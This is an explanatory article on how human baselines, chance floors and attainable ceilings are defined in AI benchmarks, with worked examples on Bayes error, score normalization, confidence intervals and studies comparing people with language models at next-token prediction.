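# Human baselines and the 100% ceiling in AI capability benchmarks

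## Reference points on a benchmark

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Developers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do and to compare models. Most benchmarks have an answer key, which holds the right answer to each item or, for programming tasks, automatic tests that a correct program passes. A response counts as right when it matches the answer or passes the tests. Accuracy is the percentage of items a test-taker gets right.

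To judge whether 80% is a good score, we need reference points, which are other scores to compare it with. If coin-flipping earns 50% and most adults get nearly everything right, 80% is poor. If specialists average 35%, it is surprisingly high. If a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong, 80% may be the highest score an honest test-taker can get. Some reference points come from giving the test to people, and others come from reasoning about the test itself. The 100% ceiling is usually of the second kind. It is the right maximum only if every item has a correct answer that a test-taker could work out and the key contains that answer.

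### Chance, and the choice of people

The lowest commonly used reference point is chance, the score that random answering earns on average. It is 25% when each item has four options, and close to zero when the test-taker has to write out a number or a program. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmark quality, gives points to developers who report chance for every task, because readers otherwise cannot tell how much of a score comes from ability rather than the format.

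The chance score on a benchmark is easy to get slightly wrong. A public leaderboard put chance at 10% for MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test that nominally has ten options per question. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic, a user of the leaderboard's forum, pointed out that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options. True chance is therefore between 10.2% and 14%, depending on how many options those questions have.

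A human baseline is the score people reach on a benchmark under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on who the people are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so a "human level" averaged over everyone is easier for a machine to reach than one averaged over healthy, educated adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would give these adults the same tasks, instructions and tools as the model, then report the percentage of people the model outperforms.

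A sample of human scores can be summarized as a single number in several ways. The average person's score is the mean (sometimes the median) over ordinary test-takers, and the average expert's score is the same calculation for people with training in the subject. The best individual's score is the highest that any one person reached. Adding people to the sample can increase this maximum but never reduce it, whereas an average settles down as the sample grows. Burnell and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring a system to match the top scorer, and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They give the 99th percentile as an example of a very strong result.

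"Best" can also mean best on each task separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models plan machine-learning experiments. It recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and used the best attempt at each task as the expert baseline. Different experts can therefore set the baseline on different tasks, which makes it at least as demanding as any one expert's record.

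Another reference point is the majority vote, in which researchers take the answer that most of the panel gave for each item and score those answers as if one person had given them all. This score is usually higher than the average person's because individual mistakes cancel out, so it matters which of the two a published "human baseline" reports. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks, used both. The human score of 80% on a task about word meanings is an average of individual annotators' scores, while the 93.6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another comes from a majority of five people per item. The leaderboard showed both in a single human row, which the best systems beat on six of the ten tasks. On most tasks, people had also answered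 only a small part of the test (3% in the worst case), while the systems answered all of it. "Above the human baseline" therefore meant different things on different tasks, though this doesn't show that the systems were worse than people, and Declerck and colleagues don't claim that they were.

### Five people and five tasks

An invented example shows how far apart these numbers can be. Five people try the same five tasks. A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3. B solves 1, 2 and 4. C solves 1, 3 and 5, D solves 2, 4 and 5, and E solves 3, 4 and 5. Each person solves three of the five tasks, so the mean score and the best individual score are both 60%.

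If we count by task instead of by person, each task has three solvers (A, B and C for task 1). The panel union, the share of tasks that at least one member of the group solved, is therefore 100%. A solvability criterion is a rule for when a task counts as solvable, for instance that two people solved it, as in the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. All five tasks meet that criterion. The majority vote also scores 100%, since three of the five people agree on the right answer to every task.

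So 100% and 60% are both accurate scores for this panel. A model that solves four of the five tasks outscores every person who took the test, but it falls short of "human performance" if that phrase refers to the panel union.

Reference points on a benchmark can express three different claims. "People can do this" applies to each task separately, and the panel union or a solvability criterion supports it. "A typical person does this" applies to one person taking the whole test, and only an average supports it. "A perfect answerer would score this" depends on whether the items have findable answers and whether the key is correct, not on how people perform. In the example, the figures for the three claims are 100%, 60% and 100%, and a reader who sees only "humans score 100%" cannot tell which claim the number refers to.

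The panel union also depends on the number of people in the panel. In the example, one person covers 60% of the tasks, two people cover 90% on average over all possible pairs, and any three people cover everything. If each of *k* people solves each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected union is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten people who each solve 30% of the tasks would together solve 97% of them, and about 85% of the tasks would have at least two solvers. Real people are not independent, because they tend to fail the same hard tasks, so real unions grow more slowly. They still grow with the size of the panel, so a panel union is hard to interpret without that size. The comparable figure for models would be the share of tasks solved by at least one of several models, or by one model in at least one of several attempts. A single attempt by one model is comparable to a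 single person's result.

### What a perfect answerer would score

Suppose next that the key to task 5 is wrong, so C, D and E lose credit for their correct answers. Someone who answers every task correctly now scores 80%. This is the attainable ceiling, the highest expected score that any test-taker who has not seen the key could reach, given chance, ambiguity and errors in the key. If A's and B's wrong answers on task 5 do not match the faulty key, the reference points change as follows.

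| Reference point | How to compute it | Key correct | Key to task 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Mean of the five scores | 60% | 48% |
| Best individual | Highest of the five scores | 60% | 60% |
| Majority vote | Score of the panel's commonest answers | 100% | 80% |
| Panel union | Tasks with at least one recorded solver | 100% | 80% |
| Solvability criterion | Tasks with at least two recorded solvers | 100% | 80% |
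| Attainable ceiling | Expected score of a perfect answerer | 100% | 80% |

The error lowers the scores of C, D and E, who knew more about task 5, to 40%, while A and B keep their 60%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents wrong answer keys in several current benchmarks.

A model could still score 100% on this test, but only by giving the faulty answer to task 5. It could do so by luck, by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or because the key was in its training data. A score above the attainable ceiling is therefore a reason for suspicion.

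Wrong keys are one source of a ceiling below 100%. Another is randomness in the outcome itself. Take an item that requires the test-taker to predict a coin known to land heads 70% of the time. The best policy is to say heads always, and it is right 70% of the time. No amount of intelligence improves on that without further information about the toss. (Someone who says heads on 70% of occasions, in an attempt to match the coin, does worse: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.)

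For a whole test, write *p*ᵢ(*j*) for the probability, given everything the test-taker can see, that *j* is the answer the key will count as right on item *i*. The best any test-taker can do is to pick the likeliest answer each time, and the expected score is then the average of those top probabilities over the *n* items:

attainable accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *p*ᵢ(*j*)

If the likeliest answers to five items have probabilities 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the highest expected accuracy is 4.1/5, or 82%. Statisticians call the shortfall from 100%, here 18%, the Bayes error. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states that, for any number of options, no rule has a lower probability of error than picking the likeliest answer. The same formula applies when the answer key contains errors. If a fifth of the keyed answers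 are wrong and nobody can tell which, the true answer to each item has a 0.8 probability of being marked right, so the ceiling is 80%.

Evaluators have to estimate these probabilities. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) asked many labellers about each item and used the share who chose each answer as its probability. For items with two options, they estimated the Bayes error by averaging the less likely answer's probability over all items. The highest attainable accuracy is one minus this average. They point out that a model whose error falls below the true Bayes error may have overfitted to the test set, that is, adapted to its particular items.

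Using few labellers per item makes the ceiling look too high. If three people label an item that is a true toss-up, they all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an estimated error of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives an estimate of one third. The estimated error therefore averages 25%, when the true figure is 50%. Ishida and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks as the number of labellers per item grows.

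Disagreement among labellers reflects how uncertain they were under the conditions they worked in, which only sometimes matches the uncertainty in the item. When the two differ, adding labellers does not help, and the estimate of the lowest possible error can be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) discusses CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with many human labels each. The labellers saw downscaled photographs, which made them less certain, and the resulting estimate was higher than the error an image-recognition model made. A model cannot have a lower error than the true minimum on average, so the estimate was too high.

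### One score under two ceilings

Researchers often fold the reference points into the score itself. They choose a floor, which becomes 0, and a ceiling, which becomes 1 (or 100%), and place the raw score between the two:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

*Scores Normalization* sets out the rules for Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. It uses chance as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, and counts anything below chance as zero. A raw accuracy of 60% on four-option questions becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 46.7%. The adjustment can make different raw scores equal. For example, 70% with two options and 60% with three both become 40%.

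If a fifth of the answers in the four-option test's key are wrong, random guessing still earns 25%, because the key still names one option in four. But the attainable ceiling is 80%, so the same raw 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 63.6%. A raw 80% becomes 100% under the corrected ceiling, compared with 73.3% under a ceiling of 100%.

The "ceiling" on a benchmark is often a score that can be exceeded. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), the top anchor is the best result known to be attainable, which may be an oracle's answer or just the strongest solution on record, which a later solution can beat. Jaffe and Sherburn rescale scores so that a naive attempt gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1, and they deliberately built tasks whose best achievable score is far above the experts' scores. A run that improves on the naive attempt by 1.5 times as much as the best expert did scores 1.5.

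A program's score can change greatly depending on which human performance is set at 100%. For years, researchers scored programs on Atari games with random play at 0% and a human baseline at 100%. On that scale, Rainbow, a leading program of its day, had a median score of about 200% across the games, which seems well above human level. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the usual baseline with the human world records. Rainbow's median fell to 4.20%, and it beat the record in only 2 of 58 games. On the old scale, the records had a median of about 4,400%.

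Playing time explains little of that gap. Record holders played for hours and the programs' scores came from 30-minute games, but when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, lifting the time limit raised its median only from 2.61% to 2.83%. By 2021 researchers had programs that beat the usual baseline on all 57 games of the standard set, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still argued that they were far from superhuman and that world records should be the reference point. Both scales are calculated correctly, but "superhuman" means better than the baseline player on one and better than the best player on the other.

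### Sampling error in a small panel

Human testing is expensive and panels are often small, so a human baseline has sampling error. Another panel from the same population could have given a different number. In the example, three out of five people solved task 1, which gives only a rough estimate of the share of the wider population that would solve it.

The textbook method takes the observed share *p* and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives a 95% confidence interval of *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For three out of five this runs from 17% to 103%. An upper limit above 100% is a sign that the method does not suit a sample this small. It fails in a worse way when all five people succeed, because the formula then gives an interval of zero width, as though five people had settled the matter. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson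 interval instead, which holds up with as few as three trials. With *z* = 1.96, it has

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 5, the centre is 0.984/1.768 = 0.557 and the half-width is 1.108 × 0.294 = 0.326, so the interval runs from 23% to 88%. A result of three solvers out of five is compatible with both a task that most people fail and one that nearly everyone can do. If all five had solved it, the interval would run from 57% to 100%. The choice of method still matters at moderate sample sizes. For a proportion of 0.88 in 30 observations, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an interval of 0.763 to 0.996 by the textbook formula and 0.719 to 0.955 by Wilson's.

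Averaging over tasks reduces the uncertainty less than the number of attempts suggests. The panel succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, which would give a narrower interval, 41% to 77%, if the attempts were independent. But attempts by the same person or at the same task are not independent. Estimating the error from the spread between people is no better here, because all five scored exactly 60%, which makes the estimated error zero. The tasks are also a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the particular questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the larger population of similar questions and has wider intervals. NIST drew the distinction for models, but it applies equally to a human average.

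Adding participants reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make an unrepresentative sample representative. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI personas stay consistent under questioning, recruited people in waves and recalculated its human baseline at 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63 participants, stopping once the numbers had stabilized. That stopping rule is sensible, but participants were recruited through referrals from other participants, and they were mostly in their twenties to forties and disproportionately Korean. The stable average therefore still describes that particular group.

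Showing that people can do a task takes less statistical evidence than showing that a typical person does it. If two out of ten people solve a task and luck is not a plausible explanation, the task is solvable, and no confidence interval is needed. The share of people who could solve it is much less certain, with a Wilson interval from 6% to 51%. If all ten people fail, the interval still reaches 28%, so a quarter of the population may be able to solve the task.

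## People doing a language model's own task: predicting the next token

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole word with the space before it and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 family. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Models learn to answer exam questions or write programs as a by-product, and most human baselines come from tasks of that sort. But researchers can also have people predict the next token.

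### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon published the first such experiment in 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need. A letter the reader can predict with certainty needs 0 bits. If all 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) were always equally likely, each would need log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

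Speakers of a language know a lot about its statistics that they can't state, so Shannon tested this knowledge by having people read part of a passage and guess the next letter. The subject kept guessing until right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 symbols took more than five guesses. When the subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 trials.

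These counts limit what the entropy can be. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on guess number *i*, then

Σᵢ *i*(*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i* ≤ entropy ≤ −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

The upper bound holds because the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Someone who guessed in the same order as the subject could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone, so the text's entropy cannot exceed the maximum entropy of a list with those frequencies.

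Suppose the subject finds 80% of letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice between two candidates, with an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60% of the letters might be certain and 40% might be toss-ups between two candidates. The subject would guess half the toss-ups correctly and still score 80% on the first guess, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per letter. The formulas give 0.4 and 0.72 as the bounds. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* makes the same point about real text: some letters, such as those at the beginning of a word, are harder to guess than others, and the totals don't show how the difficulty is distributed.

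With 100 preceding letters known, Shannon's lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The upper bound holds for any guesser, however poor, apart from sampling error, which Shannon acknowledged was considerable. The proof of the lower bound assumes a guesser who always tries letters from most to least probable, which people don't do. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough in other ways to more than offset this.

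### One guess per token

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same test on web text. Most of the work took place at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The 60 participants in the first experiment were staff and advisers of the laboratory or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality, and they earned $30 an hour. Each participant got a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the next token. After each guess, a website showed the correct token and the participant moved on to the next one. The score was top-1 accuracy, the percentage of tokens for which the first choice is right.

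The participants made 18,530 guesses, with a mean accuracy of 29%. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was more accurate than every participant.

The 29% score is lower than the 80% of Shannon's subject partly because a token in this text averages 4.5 characters, whereas Shannon's subject guessed single letters. If letters were independent, someone who guessed each one with 80% accuracy would get four or five in a row right about 37% of the time. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a neuroscience study by Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in which 50 people predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript and GPT-2 predicted 36%. The human figure therefore seems roughly right, though the gap between people and models depends on the text and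 the model.

The models might have had an unfair advantage if their training data included the test passages. To check, Shlegeris and colleagues compared accuracy on training text and held-out text from the Pile, a collection used to train two of the model families. GPT-Neo-125M scored 48.1% on the training text and 48.3% on the held-out text, so memorized passages are unlikely to explain its lead. Sources differ on the exact score of GPT-3, the largest model. An earlier LessWrong post by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, put it at 49% rather than 56%, but both figures are far above the participants' scores.

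Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracies were all between 26% and 32%. With 500 guesses, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so much of the difference among the seven could be luck. Following each player's accuracy over time would be a better test of learning, but these figures only compare frequent players with the rest.

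### Perplexity, and why people cannot report it

Top-1 accuracy measures only whether the predictor's first choice is right. A model that gives the right token a probability of 90% gets the same credit as one that gives it 40%, as long as no other token ranks higher. Training rewards the whole set of probabilities, which is usually scored by perplexity. Perplexity is 2^*L*, where the loss *L* is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to each token that actually came next.

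If a predictor assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive correct tokens, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a predictor choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, so if the third probability were 1/1,024, the perplexity would be about 20.

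A model produces all its probabilities automatically, but nobody can write down 50,000 of them for each word of a text. Asking only for the probability of the right token would give the answer away. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed people two candidate tokens, one of them the true next token, and asked how likely it was that the first was correct. Such answers give ratios of probabilities, and ratios are enough because all the probabilities have to add up to 1. If *h*(*x*) is the probability that people give to token *x*, *y* is the true token, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the ratio *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*), then

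*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σₓ *r*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose the original text reads "a cup of tea" and only three tokens can follow "a cup of". People give tea a probability of 40%, coffee 50% and water 10%. Dividing each probability by tea's gives ratios of 1, 1.25 and 0.25. These add up to 2.5, and 1/2.5 gives back tea's 40%.

With a real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 comparisons per token, nearly all of them with absurd candidates. Importance sampling reduces the work. Instead of going through every candidate, the experimenter draws a few from a distribution that favours plausible ones, and then weights the answers to undo the favouring. Shlegeris and colleagues drew candidates from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. Writing *g* for that model's probabilities, the estimate is

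*h*(*y*)/*g*(*y*) ≈ 1 / (average over the drawn tokens *x* of [*g*(*y*)/*g*(*x*)] × *r*(*x*, *y*))

Suppose the model gives tea 50%, and coffee and water 25% each. Four typical draws would be tea, tea, coffee and water, with weighted ratios of 1, 1, 2.5 and 0.5, which average 1.25. People's probability for the right token is therefore 1/1.25, or 80%, of the model's, which matches the example, where people give tea 40% and the model gives it 50%. People's loss on this token is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits, higher than the model's. Averaging these differences over many tokens and adding the model's known loss gives the human loss, which can then be converted to perplexity.

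Fifty-four people took part in this experiment. Nineteen finished a set of 40 questions and eleven finished a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons. Shlegeris and colleagues pooled the answers as if everyone had the same probabilities in mind, an assumption described in the forum post as "dubious".

### Why the reward had weights

The players knew that a language model had supplied the wrong candidate, and a clever player would use that. In the example, the model proposes tea twice as often as coffee, so when the two appear together, tea is more likely to be the decoy. The chance that coffee is genuine and tea the decoy is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. An honest player who knew all this would say 71% for coffee. But the experimenters need the answer based on language alone, which is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. In the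 extreme case, a player who thought the model's text was indistinguishable from real text would answer 50% every time, and the experimenters would learn nothing about that player's predictions.

Shlegeris and colleagues corrected for this with the scoring. A player who gives probability *p* to token *x* earns *g*(*x*) log *p* if *x* is the true token, and *g*(*y*) log(1 − *p*) if *y* is. For coffee and tea, the expected reward is then proportional to

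0.25 × 0.25 × log *p* + 0.10 × 0.5 × log(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* = 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.05), or 56%, as intended. The weights cancel regardless of what the player believes about how the model chooses decoys.

The method works only if players choose the answers that maximize their expected reward, which Shlegeris and colleagues call "a questionable assumption". Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the wording on the screen probably added to the difficulty. The instruction was to answer as if the other token were uniformly random, but the question that followed was how confident they were that token A had appeared in the original text. In the example, a player following the instruction should answer 56%, while a player taking the question literally should answer 71%.

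The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of the models, including GPT-2-small. In the forum post, even a two-layer toy model did better than people.

### What the answer format cost the players

Players could choose from only 11 answers: 1%, 99%, and the multiples of ten in between. This restriction can distort the perplexity estimate. Suppose the player and GPT-2-small both give the true token a 90% probability and spread the other 10% evenly over 100 tokens. In ten draws from the model, typically nine will be the true token, for which the website filled in "equally likely" without asking, and one will be an unlikely token. If the player could report the exact odds, 900 to 1, the estimated perplexity for this item would be 1.1, which is correct.

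The most confident answer a player can give is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. This makes the unlikely token seem nine times as probable as the player thinks it is. Because that one token represents all 100, the estimated perplexity rises to 2.0. For a cautious player who answers 90%, it rises to 12. People with the same knowledge of English could give any of these three answers.

As a control, Shlegeris and colleagues limited the models to the same 11 answers, and still concluded that people did worse. They then rounded everyone's answers further, to five options and then three. The models' perplexity rose a great deal, while the human perplexity hardly changed. So the models had been gaining a lot from precise and extreme probabilities, and the players had not, either because they avoided extreme answers or because they gave them at the wrong times. One reader of their post, who played the 40-question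 set, reported scoring 747 points, against 755 for a 12-layer model and −55 for the two-layer one, and lost the most points by failing to tell 99% cases from 90% cases. Another reader scored 175 to the two-layer model's 921. Two volunteers are a small sample, but such a wide gap between them suggests the game measures skill with probabilities at least as much as knowledge of English.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Sometimes people think a token fairly likely and GPT-2-small almost never draws it. Such a token would raise the estimated perplexity sharply if it came up, but with about ten draws per prompt it usually doesn't, so the method tends to underestimate the perplexity of anyone it measures. Shlegeris and colleagues tried it on models whose loss they knew, and the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low with about 40 draws. With only ten draws the error could be larger.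 Random halves of the players gave the same ranking, so a few bad players did not cause it, but this doesn't remove a bias that all players share. The safest conclusion from the second experiment is close to one that Shlegeris and colleagues draw themselves, that people are worse than GPT-2-small at giving calibrated probabilities for one token against another. (Probabilities are calibrated when, for example, things given 90% happen 90% of the time.)

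The first experiment is better evidence about prediction, because a player only had to name a token. The format was still unfamiliar, since few people know where a tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, would split a long word. The website rejected strings that were not tokens, but this did not tell players which token to expect. Shlegeris and colleagues repeated the analysis on whole-word tokens only, which were 62% of the total, and the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. Part of the original gap may have come from the tokenizer. But the filter also removed many rare proper nouns, on which models have an advantage over people, and this may also have made the test easier for people. For perplexity, keeping only the 84 whole-word items out of 120 did not change the conclusion.

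Readers of the forum post also objected that people had too little practice at the task. A program is called superhuman at Go when it beats players who trained for years and were the best of a large population, but nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. One commenter argued that the brain may predict language very well internally, but that a person new to the guessing game has no way to turn those predictions into answers. Others replied that models are scored on what they can do in practice, and that people should be too.

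Given this objection, the 29% is a good human baseline for motivated beginners, and the results of the seven frequent players suggest that five hours of play would not change it much. It doesn't measure what a trained specialist could reach, let alone what the brain computes without our noticing. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but they think the best humans are very unlikely to beat substantially larger models.

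Peer review led to several of these checks, including the one on whole words. Roger later commented under the post that the original results had been "slightly overstated". He was still confident that people do much worse than the smallest models that are used in practice to generate text, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

### The claim that human perplexity is 12

Before this study, an estimate much more favorable to people was in circulation. In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave human perplexity as about 12 and GPT-3's as 20.5, which would make people clearly better at predicting the next token. The two figures come from different collections of text, but Shlegeris and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because GPT-2 scored only slightly worse on one collection than on the other. How the human figure was derived is a much bigger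 problem.

Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) estimated human perplexity in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, though they describe it as difficult to determine. Their participants rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") rather than predicting words. Shen and colleagues scored each source of sentences by dividing its number of 3s by its number of 0s. They plotted the scores of several language models against the models' perplexities and fitted a cubic curve. They then extended the curve to the score of human-written sentences and took the perplexity at that point as the human estimate.

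Human sentences scored far higher than those of any model in the fit, the best of which was a small network of a type no longer used for this purpose. The estimate of 12 therefore depends on the shape of a cubic curve well outside its data, where a slightly different curve could give a very different value. The method also wrongly assumes that anyone who writes perfectly human sentences must predict text well enough to have low perplexity. A writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, whereas a predictor has to give the right probability to all of them, including choices of phrase that don't affect whether the text makes sense. GPT-2, for example, predicts text better than people do, even though it writes less coherently.

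A second claim concerned LAMBADA, a test of guessing single words from a long context. It put human perplexity at 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3. OpenAI gave no source for the human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect it was an educated guess based on how LAMBADA was created. In any case, the test covers only a narrow selection of words.

### Neither 100% nor the human score is the ceiling

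No predictor can reach 100% accuracy on ordinary text, because the writer usually could have continued in several good ways. After "I purchased a", even a reader with perfect knowledge of English can't be sure of the next word. The ceiling on accuracy is the average probability of the most likely next word. The entropy of the text sets the lower limit on perplexity, which is calculated from a predictor's average loss. That loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for errors in the predictor's probabilities, so it can't be lower than the entropy.

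Shannon's bounds give a rough idea of that limit. Multiplying 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter by 4.5 letters per token gives 2.7 to 5.9 bits per token, which Buck and colleagues convert to a perplexity between 7 and 60. Their own estimate of human perplexity was above this range. They suggest that poor calibration and the coarse answer scale partly explain the gap, and that Shannon's subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been better or more practised. Shannon also asked only for guesses in order, not probabilities, so being overcautious could not worsen his subjects' scores.

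In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next letter instead, at odds of 27 for 1. If someone divides all their money among the letters in proportion to their true probabilities, the entropy can be calculated from how fast the money grows. The method can therefore converge on one value, while guess counts give only a range. But the results again depend on calibration, since a person who bets badly loses money even when they know which letter is most likely.

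Models now give a tighter upper bound than people do on the lowest perplexity that a text's entropy allows. On held-out text from the Pile, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had one of about 12.5 (±4.4). The lowest attainable perplexity on that text is therefore at most about 12.5, but how much lower it is remains unknown. Top-1 accuracy rose only from 48% for GPT-Neo-125M to 58% for GPT-J, which may mean that the ceiling is not far above 58% or that larger models would keep improving slowly.

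In the cloze task, psychologists ask many people to continue the same text, and the share who supply a word is its cloze probability. These probabilities don't give the ceiling, because people do not choose words in proportion to how often writers use them. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) describes human answers as more concrete, more familiar and more closely tied in meaning to the preceding words than would be expected from word frequencies on the web. Collecting enough answers is also impractical. Reliably comparing the probabilities of two unlikely words would take many millions of participants, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026).

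The models that beat people in the 2022 study are now old (GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-3 from 2020, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J from 2021). Later comparisons with people have mostly looked at reading speed, since people read predictable words faster. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched people's reading times better. Oh and Linzen report that this relationship has since reversed. Newer models easily predict many words that slow human readers down, which Oh and Linzen take as evidence that the models now predict far better than readers do.

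They attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has memorized the relevant fact can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers cannot do. Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier parts of the same text. In experiments with repeated passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people who had just read the same words predicted them less accurately.

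## People answering in the model's role

In the next-token game, people did the model's task but answered as themselves, which was fair because the right token is the same whoever guesses. For some other questions, the right answer depends on who is answering. An adult with a normal memory should say yes to "Can you recall earlier conversations?", while a language model running without stored history should say no.

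Another example is sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes asking Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature. Gemini usually replied that it had no such setting, which was false, and some of its replies confused the setting with body temperature. A person who gave the same reply would be telling the truth, but the reply would be wrong according to the answer key.

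An ordinary human baseline fails on questions about the test-taker when the answer key describes a model. Suppose these questions make up half of a test, and the other half asks about the world. A person who answers everything truthfully could score 50%, and a model that scored 60% would have beaten this person only because of that key.

Researchers can still involve people, using one of three designs. People can answer as if they were the model, which gives a role-played baseline. They can answer the model's prompt as themselves. Or they can judge something about the model's input as outside observers.

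### Briefing people to answer as the model

Role-played baselines are older than language models. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and with a man told to impersonate her. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often, which makes the man's success rate the reference point for the machine. People have also posed as machines. *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) describes the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a software developer pretends to be the computer and replies to users to learn what they want from it.

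Both precedents depend on how other people react, whereas a benchmark scores the actor's answers against a key. Few published benchmarks have a role-played baseline of this kind, and no standard procedure exists for building one. The builder has to decide who takes part, what they know about the model, what they may look up and how to mark their answers.

For questions about a language model, an expert is someone who knows how language models work, for example that they read tokens instead of letters. Testing a sample of the general public would mostly measure how well known these facts are. That is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of how hard the questions are for someone who understands the facts.

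The briefing should give participants whatever the model could know about itself, but not the answer key. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) notes that a model which correctly reports being GPT-4o probably got this from its prompt or from finetuning, which is further training on selected examples. Telling participants that they are GPT-4o therefore only replaces what the developer told the model. Memory needs more care, because some chat products store notes from earlier conversations and others don't. The briefing should mention such notes if the model's prompt does, and leave participants to work it out if the model has to.

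It is reasonable to let the expert search the web, since the model read a large part of it in training and the expert did not. It is not reasonable to give the expert access to the model itself, because the expert would run it and copy down its behaviour. Some of the model's restrictions have no human equivalent. For example, Binder and colleagues make models predict their own behaviour without writing out any reasoning first. A person can't be prevented from thinking before answering, so the closest substitute is a short time limit.

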